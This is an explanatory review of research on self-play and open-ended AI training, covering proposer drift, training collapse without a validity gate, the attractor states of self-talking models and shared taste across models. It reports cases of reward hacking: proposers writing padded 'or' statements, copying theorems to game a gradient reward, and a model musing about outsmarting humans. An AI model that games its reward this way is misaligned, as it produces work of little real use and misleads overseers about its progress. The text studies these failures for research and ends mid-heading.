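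Most of the improvement came without rewarding the proposer. Zhao and colleagues raised a general 7-billion-parameter model's score from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method. When they trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the score still reached 45.4, so the proposer's reward added 1.4 of the 7 points. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the score by 3 points. The project page for *R-Zero* reports a similar result. A 4-billion-parameter model rose from 27.1 to 34.3 after one round, but it reached 30.8, about half of the gain, with an untrained proposer. Its score rose to 34.9 after a second round and slipped to 34.6 after a third.

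A proposer that has not been trained to write problems depends on its prompt and its earlier training for what counts as a good one. The prompts in *Absolute Zero* ask for code that needs "deep algorithmic reasoning", describe the exercise as an I.Q. test, and suggest features such as trees, graphs and recursion. People chose the programming language, the types of task and this description of what makes a puzzle worth solving, though they did not write or select the training problems.

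The proposer also satisfied that description in unintended ways. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues told it to build new programs from earlier ones so that the tasks would get harder over time, but it often wrote a program that only returned the earlier program's result. They also found that the proposer's programs were on average slightly more convoluted than the solver's programs for doing the same thing.

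### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues call some of the Llama model's reasoning an "uh-oh moment". While proposing a task at training step 132, the model wrote that it should design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

One passage is very weak evidence that the model had a lasting wish to outsmart people, which would be drift towards a new aim. The prompt had told the model to write a difficult puzzle for a "test subject", and the passage reads like an exaggerated version of that instruction. Zhao and colleagues say they saw several worrying passages from this model, but they print only one. They don't say how common such passages were or whether the model also wrote them before self-play, so readers can't tell whether the training caused them. They reasonably conclude that a system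 which chooses its own tasks still needs oversight, because a reward that depends only on the solve rate doesn't limit the reasoning behind a task.

### Drift towards statements joined by "or"

The best evidence on drift comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies had and examined the problems the proposer wrote. They wanted the solver to prove as many as possible of 3,323 "target problems", which were theorems written for the proof checker Lean. The proposer and solver were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model.

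In each round, the solver tries every target eight times. For each target it has never solved, the proposer sees the statement and writes a simpler, related theorem. The solver attempts these new theorems too, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of problems it solves at most half the time. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward depends on both this score and the solve rate.

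Bailey and colleagues compared the full method with three reduced versions and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone:

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Guide | Proposer trained | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | most |
| No guide | yes | no | yes | slightly fewer |
| Frozen proposer | yes | no | no | fewer again |
| No targets shown | no | no | yes | no more than ordinary training |

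Without the guide, the proposer gradually shifted to long statements whose conclusions joined several claims with "or". By the end, these made up over 80% of its problems, compared with under 10% of the target set. Its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the target set. With the guide, both figures stayed close to the target set's.

An example suggests why such statements earn a high reward. One could claim that for every whole number $n$, either $n$ is divisible by 7, or $n^3$ is greater than 50, or $n^2+n$ is even. The last part is always true, so the statement is provable, but a solver that tries to prove either of the other parts will fail. The proposer can keep adding clauses that lower the solve rate without making the theorem impossible to prove, even though a solver that finds the right clause has proved only an easy fact.

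The unguided proposer did very well by its own measure, giving the solver many more problems to train on than the guided one did, but the solver proved fewer targets. This is drift by exploiting the criterion. Solve rate stood in for usefulness, and the proposer produced problems that had the right solve rate but were of little use.

The version that never saw a target did worse still. Its prompt told the proposer to choose a random area of mathematics and write something "interesting and mathematically meaningful", though the reward did not depend on whether the theorems were interesting. The proposer wrote plenty of theorems that were difficult for the solver, but training on them solved no more targets than ordinary training did. In OMNI-EPIC, a similar request had seemed to make tasks more varied. Bailey and colleagues counted only solved targets, so the theorems may have been useful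 for other purposes.

### How much the drift cost

Bailey and colleagues estimated how many targets each version would eventually solve by fitting an S-shaped curve to its progress. The curve's ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. When they refitted the curve to random halves of the data from the run with the guide, the ceiling had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so they advise caution about any difference smaller than that.

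The difference of 1.6 points is only a little larger, and both ceilings are uncertain. Dropping the last 30% of the data from the guided run also lowered its ceiling by 1.6%. Refitting the curve also can't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the training. The guided version's lead at every point in the run is better evidence for the guide.

The proposer's problems therefore drifted to an extreme, but the drift did little measured harm. Even the unguided proposer was more useful than a frozen one, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the frozen one wrote. The unguided proposer still saw an unsolved target each time, which probably kept some of its problems relevant. The full method also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training never solved. With it, the small model eventually proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter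 version did in four attempts at each.

Self-play can also fail because the solver's answers lose variety. With a different training method, the solver soon gave almost the same answer on every attempt at a problem, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer got no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than ordinary training.

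### What the guide rewards

The guide rates a new theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also marks redundancy as 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. The program combines these into one score:

$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big).$$

The highest possible score is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. If complexity is 3 or 4, the program sets the score to 0 whatever the relevance. It then multiplies the guide's score by the solve-rate reward, which is $1-s$, or 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Suppose the proposer writes these three theorems and none is among the easiest:

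| Theorem | Solved | $1-s$ | Guide's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly useful, one plain conclusion | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| Same branch of mathematics, cluttered, with an unnecessary assumption | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 1.75 |
| Three unrelated claims joined by "or" | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

The useful theorem would rank last by solve rate alone, but it ranks first by the product, and the "or" statement scores 0. Before training the proposer, the program rescales the products so that the highest in the batch becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. If these three were the whole batch, the rewards would be 1, 0.33 and 0.

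Bailey and colleagues call this self-guidance because the guide starts as a copy of the model it guides, but people supplied much of the judgement. During a long test run, the researchers repeatedly read the proposer's output, looked for flaws and changed the guide's prompt to penalise those flaws. The final prompt specifically mentions unrelated clauses joined by "or". The experiment is good evidence that people can stop a form of drift once they have seen and described it, but much weaker evidence that a language model would notice a new form unaided.

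The guide does not learn during training, which keeps it from changing along with the proposer. But Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on which problems led the solver to solve a target. That would make the guide more accurate, but it would then need checking for drift too.

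### What happens without a gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied a more drastic failure, in which the solver loses the abilities it started with. They argue that researchers have focused too much on the reward and too little on which tasks enter training. In their system, which resembles Absolute Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model writes Python programs and predicts their output. A gate admits a program to training only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, almost any proposed program enters training.

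The experiments also varied whether each reward was grounded or intrinsic. The solver's reward is grounded if the executor checks each answer, and intrinsic if it depends on agreement among 16 answers to the same task. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate. It is grounded if success means matching the executor's output, and intrinsic if success means matching the output the proposer claimed.

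Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, then repeated them in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table gives accuracy after training. Accuracy before training was about 0.14 for Python and 0.53 for the artificial language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
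| on | grounded | grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| on | grounded | intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| on | intrinsic | intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| off | grounded | grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| off | intrinsic | grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| off | grounded | intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| off | intrinsic | intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In every Python run with the gate, the model learned, even when neither reward used the true answer. Runs without the gate all ended close to zero, and using the true answer in both rewards did not prevent this.

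Rewarding the solver for agreeing with itself explains some of these collapses. Suppose 12 of its 16 answers are 7, the other 4 are 8, and the correct answer is 8. Each wrong answer earns 12/16 = 0.75 and each correct one earns 0.25, so training makes 7 more likely. Once all 16 answers are 7, every answer earns the full reward of 1, and accuracy on that task is zero. Without a gate, the two Python runs with an intrinsic solver reached this state on nearly all their training tasks within about 200 steps. Ambiguous tasks earned higher rewards than clean ones because the solver agreed on them most easily.

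A grounded solver collapsed in a different way. The ungated proposer wrote Python programs whose output could change from run to run, for example with the order in which the computer stored items, so a single run didn't provide a reliable answer key. The small language doesn't allow such programs, and there the grounded solvors stayed near their starting accuracy. The valid answer key prevented collapse, but the solvers didn't learn much.

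### A grounded proposer that hastened collapse

When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, a grounded proposer, which has access to the truth, led to collapse in fewer steps than an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, so the solver can settle more quickly on a shared answer, whether or not it is correct.

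The explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is a difference in speed between two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the small language, the grounded proposer's solver finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards led to an accuracy of 0.67 in Python. The practical lesson, which is narrower than the name suggests, is that grounding the proposer doesn't make up for rewarding the solver for agreeing with itself.

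### Small leaks

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of invalid programs through the gate. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its accuracy on a separate test of the same skill barely changed (0.674 to 0.668). The test score was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak.

Even this collapse did not show up in the average of a broader test, which mixed output prediction with other skills. At a 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value, so someone who watched only that number would have thought the system was working well. The gap on training tasks gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires true answers, which systems like R-Zero are designed to do without.

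A perfect gate also has a limit. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool. The solver kept learning from old tasks for a while, then stopped improving. Letting in invalid programs didn't help, even after 150 steps with a strict gate. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside, which would give people another chance to choose what the system learns.

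### Valid problems and relevant problems

*Survive or Collapse* concludes that the gate matters more than the reward, while *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* found that changing the reward stopped the drift. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different failures. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, the solver's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In Bailey and colleagues' unguided run, the solver kept proving more targets, though fewer than it could have, while the proposer's problems became ugly and unhelpful.

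In that run, Lean did much of what a gate does. The solver can't train on a false theorem, because Lean will never accept a proof of it, and the proposer earns nothing for writing one. Statements joined by "or" pass this test easily, since they are true, provable and unambiguous. A gate for valid tasks can therefore keep training stable, but it doesn't make the tasks relevant to anything. Pu and colleagues describe their gate as complementary to Bailey and colleagues' guide.

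Pu and colleagues could ignore relevance because they tested the solver mainly on the skill it was practising. The household robot's owners need to consider it, because nearly all arrangements of forks would pass a check for physical possibility alone.

### CompassPlay rewards an effect on chosen problems

*CompassPlay* (2026) includes relevance in the reward without using a model to judge it. People supply a small reference set of problems that represent what they want the solver to get better at. The proposer gets a higher reward for a task if training on it would also help the solver with the reference set.

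SOAR, an earlier method, directly tests whether proposed problems help the solver learn. It trains a copy of the solver on a group of problems, tests the copy on reference problems, and uses the gain in accuracy as the reward. This measures learning progress on a test that someone has chosen, but it takes a lot of compute because each group needs its own training runs.

CompassPlay estimates the effect from gradients instead. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight in the network, that shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. If two problems have similar gradients, a small training step that reduces the error on one should reduce it on the other. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the proposed task's gradient $g$ and the reference set's gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$:

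$$r=\frac{\langle g,\ g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

In a network with two weights, a reference gradient of (3, 4) has length 5. A task with gradient (0, 5) scores (0 × 3 + 5 × 4)/(5 × 5) = 0.8. A task with gradient (4, −3) scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0, because training on it would not help with the reference problems. If both tasks had the same solve rate, Absolute Zero would reward them equally. CompassPlay uses the solve rate only to exclude tasks that the solver always or never gets right.

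In the main experiment, the solver practised on Python tasks like those in *Absolute Zero*, but the reference set was 32 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. The proposer never saw this set. Averaged over three runs of each method, CompassPlay scored 58.4 on coding tests, against 56.9 with Absolute Zero's reward, and 50.4 against 47.7 on mathematics tests. The mathematics advantage is less certain because the scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 for CompassPlay. In a single run with no reward for the proposer, the mathematics score was 48.0. On this evidence, Absolute Zero's reward did not improve mathematics performance, while a reward tied to mathematics problems probably improved it a little.

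CompassPlay also used less compute than SOAR. A 200-step run took 95 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while 20 steps of SOAR took 109 and ended with lower scores. The researchers rebuilt SOAR from its description and ran it only once, so the comparison is more reliable for compute than for quality.

### When the proposer can see the answer

In CompassPlay's second experiment, which used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems, the proposer learned to cheat by copying. It saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, and the reward compared the new theorem's gradient with the original's. The easiest way to match a gradient is to repeat the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies. An audit at round 39 found that 77.5% were identical to the original apart from the names of theorems and variables.

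The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording. A copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 then earns 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, while a theorem with a cosine of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. From round 60 on, close copies stayed below 0.5%. Rewarding novelty alone also prevented copying, but it solved fewer targets than the plain solve-rate reward. The combination solved the most, but only slightly, with 2,031 targets after 150 rounds compared with 2,010 for the solve-rate reward. Its main advantage was that it reached the solve-rate reward's final total with 40% less computing. The researchers ran each method once.

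### Steering with a target set

A target set lets people guide training with examples. The owners of the household robot could list jobs that it can't yet do, such as carrying a full tray or putting plates where a wheelchair user can reach them. The robot would still invent its own exercises, but it would get a reward only for those that helped with something on the list, so moving a fork by a millimetre would earn nothing unless it helped the robot learn one of those jobs.

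Whoever makes the list then has most of the influence. In *CompassPlay* the researchers picked the 32 problems. Both that study and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* used mathematical targets, so neither shows how far a different kind of set would redirect the same system. Bailey and colleagues started from a public collection of school to undergraduate problems that software had translated into Lean. They removed those that existing provers solved easily or could prove false, took 5,000 at random, and had a language model reject any that looked impossible. This is a sensible way to get hard, solvable problems, but nobody considered whether a particular theorem was worth proving.

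CompassPlay's outside reference set comes with solutions, so somebody must already know how to do what the examples represent. Bailey and colleagues' method can target problems that nobody has solved, as long as a program can recognise a correct solution. It would be harder to use for housework, where no program can reliably check whether a room is tidy.

Target sets also make a system less open-ended. Bailey and colleagues' proposer writes problems only for targets the solver has not yet proved, so it would have nothing left to write if the solver proved all 3,323. People would then have to add new targets for training to continue. If a model added them instead, it would need its own criterion for which targets are worth adding.

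## Language models left to interact without a task

If people stopped adding targets to a self-play system, the models in it would have to pick their own. Several studies show what language models do without a task. In the longest experiment, from *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model talked to one another for 1,000 rounds with no topic, role, goal or reward.

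### A thousand rounds of conversation

The copies spoke in random order. Each one saw the recent conversation and could retrieve older parts from a memory. A separate program routed the messages but added nothing to the conversation. Kong and colleagues ran this setup three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

They cut each run into blocks of ten rounds. One measure counts the different words used so far. The others compare the meanings of blocks by the cosine distance between their embeddings, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is 0 if the embeddings point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Within-run diversity is a block's distance from the first block of the same run. Cross-run diversity is the average distance between blocks from different runs at the same point.

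The vocabulary kept growing for all 1,000 rounds. The distance from the start rose early and then levelled off, averaging only 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. Separate runs of the same model stayed fairly close to one another.

A conversation that covers a wide range of subjects from the beginning can stay close to its starting point without narrowing, so Kong and colleagues also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a stretch of text contains for its length. The score fell by only 0.020 between the early and late rounds. The comparison with people is stronger evidence. In Reddit discussions matched for topic and length, people moved 0.140 further from their starting point than the models did, and their Vendi score was 0.313 higher. But a Reddit thread can draw on many people with different lives, so this comparison doesn't show which difference between people and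 models explains the gap.

### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change, including raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random. When they raised it from 0 to 2 for Microsoft's Phi-4, the model's vocabulary grew 36-fold, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. This is probably because text generated at such a high temperature is close to a random mixture of words, and long random mixtures all have much the same overall meaning.

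Kong and colleagues also asked for diversity in the prompt, removed the memory, used up to ten copies, mixed models from different companies and injected random disturbances every 30 rounds. They tried models with weaker safety training, and adjusted one model's internal activity to make it less inclined to agree with its partners. None of these changes produced a statistically reliable increase in either measure of meaning. However, most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit, and they tested only one or a few versions of each idea.

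The only change that raised a score was reinforcement learning that rewarded a small model, Qwen-7B, for diverse output. Cross-run diversity rose significantly, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that each run had degenerated into repeating its own nonsense. If one run repeats "lantern" and another repeats "forty", the distance between them is large, although neither is exploring anything. This is drift by exploiting the criterion, like the robot that earns novelty by nudging a fork. The problem was visible in the word count, because the vocabulary soon stopped growing.

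### Why the conversations settle

Kong and colleagues think the cause may be feedback within the conversation. A language model predicts the next word from the text so far, so whatever has been common in the conversation becomes more likely to appear again. Nearly all the words that were common early in a run survived, while rare ones disappeared. The researchers also examined attention heads, the parts of a network that draw on earlier text, in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Some of the heads that grew more active during the conversation find an earlier sequence and make the model more likely to continue it in the same way. The repeated continuation was the model's top prediction in 61% of 759 such cases.

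A single copy responding to its own output also levelled off, so agreement between partners can't be the whole explanation. The evidence about attention heads comes from one small model, and Kong and colleagues present the mechanism as a possible explanation.

These conversations also lacked outside feedback, which most learning systems have. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, usually with people auditing the results. A household robot that drops a plate learns something it could not have learned by rereading its own notes. Random disturbances are a poor substitute for such feedback because they carry no information about whether an idea works. Kong and colleagues' results therefore give reason to doubt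 that models can explore indefinitely by talking, but they don't show what happens when a model can run experiments. Outside checks don't rule out narrowing either, since a proposer whose theorems Lean checked still drifted towards statements joined by "or".

### Claude in conversation with itself

Anthropic described the best-known case in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on tests of the model. When two copies of the model talked freely, they turned to consciousness, then to mutual gratitude, and often ended in spiritual language, emojis or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a pattern that conversations tend to fall into from different starting points, and said it had not trained the model to do this. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who set up the experiments, recalls that "basically all of those conversations"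 followed this path. Extreme cases were rarer, and in a set of 200 conversations, a single one contained 2,725 spiral emojis, about nine tenths of the total.

Later Claude models settle on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6 it was performativity, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself. According to *Section 7*, from the same set of notes, Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, and 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops instead of bliss or emojis. The 35% figure for Opus 4 is much lower than Fish's description suggests, perhaps because the later count gave each conversation a single main topic and used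 several different opening instructions. The changes between models suggest that the most common subject depends on how each model was trained.

### End states that don't depend on the topic

The recurring end state of a conversation can also be a style of talking. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They turned each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, which mostly leaves style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies tended to end up in the same region whatever the topic. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the assigned sides, and in debates they ran three times.

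Their main score for how distinct these regions are is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between model A's end points and those of the nearest other model, B, by the spread of A's own end points. If $\mu$ is the centre of a model's end points and $W$ their spread, this equals

$$S(A)=\frac{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2+W_A+W_B}{W_A}.$$

Ko and Geiping's score is always above 1, and two models with identical end points would score 2, so a score above 1 is not a sign of separation, although they treat it as one. Four of the eight models they list score below 2. Differences in behaviour are better evidence of separation. When another model rated how much each one commented on the conversation itself, from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku averaged 0.331 and Qwen 3.5 averaged 0.116.

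Some models also changed their partners more than others did. This can be measured along a line from where a model ends up when talking with its own copy to where its partner ends up when talking with its own copy. In mixed conversations, Haiku moved about 27% of the way along this line on average, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Haiku's partners also began to comment on the conversation more. Because the models moved far off this line as well, a mixed conversation isn't just a blend of two habits. But a system that combines several models could end up with the manner of whichever one changes least.

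### Agents told to do what they want

A model in a conversation can do little except talk. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave single agents memory that lasted between cycles of activity and a way to message a human operator. Szeider told each agent in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Six models were run three times each, for ten cycles per run.

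In seven of the 18 runs, the agent invented a project. One agent running OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find paths, designed an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave warnings, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the code step by step and found four bugs. In four runs the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle with a message to the operator. It began by reading its memory instead, and revised its experiment. In the other seven runs the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

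GPT-5 and o3 built projects in every run, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in every run, and Grok 4 did something different each time. With three runs per model, this is only a rough guide to their tendencies. The set-up also encouraged some of the introspection. The prompt included the line "You exist in cycles" and described the agents as designed for exploration, and without web access or physical surroundings they had little else new to examine. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, and warns against treating them as signs of real self-awareness.

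### A recurring theme is not a goal

A theme is something a system keeps returning to, while a goal is something it takes steps to reach, for example by choosing it over alternatives or working around an obstacle. A robot that plays with forks whenever it is idle has a theme. If it hides the forks so that nobody can interrupt its play, it is pursuing a goal. Only the hiding shows drift towards a new goal, though a strong theme can still waste effort or distract a system from its task.

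The best evidence that Claude's bliss was a theme rather than a goal comes from a variation on the experiment in which the copies could end the conversation. In a system card passage reprinted by Nautilus, Anthropic reports that they did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before reaching the spiritual stage. A model trying to reach that state would have kept going. When Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, it said such conversations ought to continue, but approving of a transcript when asked is much weaker evidence of a goal than seeking out the experience.

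Less reassuringly, the same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a specific task or role in those tests. In one test, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the conversation ended in Buddhist verse. That outcome was harmless, but it shows that a theme can displace an assigned task without the model planning to abandon it.

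Szeider's o3 agent came closer to pursuing a goal, because it set an objective, stored it and worked towards it over several cycles. But Szeider had prompted it to choose something to explore, so it was following instructions when it made a plan. The experiment didn't test whether the agent was attached to its project, which would have required interrupting it or offering it something else to do.

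### Do different models share one taste?

These experiments found differences between models, but *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models are alarmingly similar. The researchers collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, gave 100 of them to over 70 models, 50 times each, and measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. For 79% of requests, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group were about a weaver.

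Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison implied. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of this criticism and describes the unrelated answers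 as a reference for scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the metaphors form two groups. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving, which makes the answers look even more uniform. More importantly, they point out that nobody had compared these answers with people's. The river is an old human metaphor for time, so the models might have been reproducing a human habit. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

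Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for single words. Each model answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times. Asked to pick any word at all, the models said "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with an older study of American students, using the first example that each student gave:

| Category and answer | Students | Models |
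|---|---|---|
| Tree: oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit: orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable: tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Occupation: doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Country: United States | 66% | 0.2% |

The most common answer was more dominant among models than among students in 18 of the 20 categories. The procedures differed, since the students listed as many examples as they could. Students from around 2004 are also a narrow sample of humanity, but a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

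Asking for something unusual still produced little variety. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success rewording their prompts. The best versions cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable metaphors from 48% to about 35%, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

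Much of the sameness seems to begin before companies train their models to be helpful. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, took a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and trained it to answer requests using examples that contained no metaphors about time. It still favoured comparing time to a river. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, 48% of its metaphors about time still used the river, and it took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change this preference. Parikh's results are mostly consistent with this. Given a shortlist of the 105 models' favourite answers, base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But later training can also introduce a shared favourite, since one base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts but did so 14% of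 the time after its first stage of training on example answers.

### When many systems use similar judges

Shared taste matters more in a judge than in a chatbot, because a judge's rejections determine what a system never works on. Suppose three laboratories run open-ended systems, and each system's judge has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing a useful kind of task. The probability that all three systems miss it is one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if the judges err independently, but one in ten if they make identical errors. With identical errors, the laboratories could not discover the gap by comparing their archives, because the same tasks would be missing from all of them.

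Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from model judges. The model scores matched the human ratings less well for answers that people rated about equally, and for answers on which people disagreed. Part of the first drop occurs because there is less variation to predict when the ratings are close together. The second drop is more worrying for a system meant to serve people with different needs, like the household with one wheelchair user.

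It is less clear that the judges make the same errors. Models that all say "oak" might still disagree about which of two projects deserves effort. Szeider asked models to assess the agents' behaviour and found stable differences between the models' assessments. Pooling judges of mathematics problems also helped when the models differed enough. The risk to the three laboratories depends on how often different judges wrongly reject the same tasks, and none of these studies measured that.

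## Proposals for keeping open-ended search to human priorities

If the judges used by several laboratories reject the same useful tasks, somebody has to notice and correct the judges. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) doubt that even a single designer who knows what they want can easily correct an open-ended system.

### Three levels of aims

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of objectives and incentives. The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, which normally includes nobody getting hurt. The explicit incentives are what the program rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agent pursues, if the search produces agents that can learn. Suppose the owners of the household robot want help around the house, and the program rewards new skills. The robot may come to seek out closed cupboards, because opening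 one has usually led to a new skill. It would then keep opening cupboards even after it had nothing left to learn from what was inside them.

In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward the result they want directly, such as a classifier's accuracy. In open-ended search, they have less control over the result because their incentives are guesses about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer's role to regulating an economy or allocating research funds.

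Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as their main example of a gap between an ideal objective and the incentives that drive a search. They treat beneficial intelligence as evolution's ideal objective. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, which seem unrelated to that objective, yet it produced people. People in turn pursue stand-ins for survival and reproduction, such as food and sex, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more of them than starvation does. Ecoffet and colleagues think such a gap, which safety researchers usually treat as a warning, also did a lot of good, because people used reason to question their inherited drives and came to value things like justice and creativity. They suggest it may even be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

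People approve of where human values ended up, but they judge by those same values, so their approval is a weak reason to let a robot outgrow its incentives. The robot's owners have no guarantee that they will like what it comes to value. Evolution on Earth is also a single run, and Ecoffet and colleagues list as an open question whether another run would produce creatures with a similar morality.

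### Foxes, toads and proposed experiments

Evidence from biology is mixed on whether people can steer an open-ended process. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what such a process has made. But an attempt to increase honey production led to killer bees, and cane toads released in Australia damaged the wildlife without solving the problem they were brought in for. One difference is that the fox breeders chose the parents in every generation, while nobody chose which toads bred. This suggests that steering depends more on repeated selection than on good starting conditions.

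Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies trying to invent a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and restricts what they share, which probably slows progress badly. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know how to get most of the benefit of the first society without its dangers, so they mostly propose experiments.

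One proposed experiment is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers. If nearly every copy of a household robot learns to cook, its designers can count on that outcome, but if one copy cooks and another builds towers of forks, the designers' settings have determined very little. In another experiment, a second program would receive an exact description of the ideal objective and learn which incentives lead a search towards it. This would test whether steering is possible, separately from whether people can describe what they want.

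They also propose a benchmark based on MAP-Elites with an image classifier. The search would have to find high-scoring images in wanted categories without ever producing one in a forbidden category. This is harder than deleting forbidden images afterwards, because the program has to predict an image's category before making it. A robot needs the same ability if a single bad experiment could hurt someone.

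In *Alignment Newsletter #115*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah welcomed this work but expected it to resemble safety work on deep reinforcement learning, with problems that differ in difficulty but not in kind. He seems right about the gaps between the three levels, since a robot trained on one fixed task can also exploit its reward or learn a stand-in for it. But the robot's designer can at least test it on that task, while the designer of an open-ended system doesn't know in advance what to test.

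### Two versions of a warning

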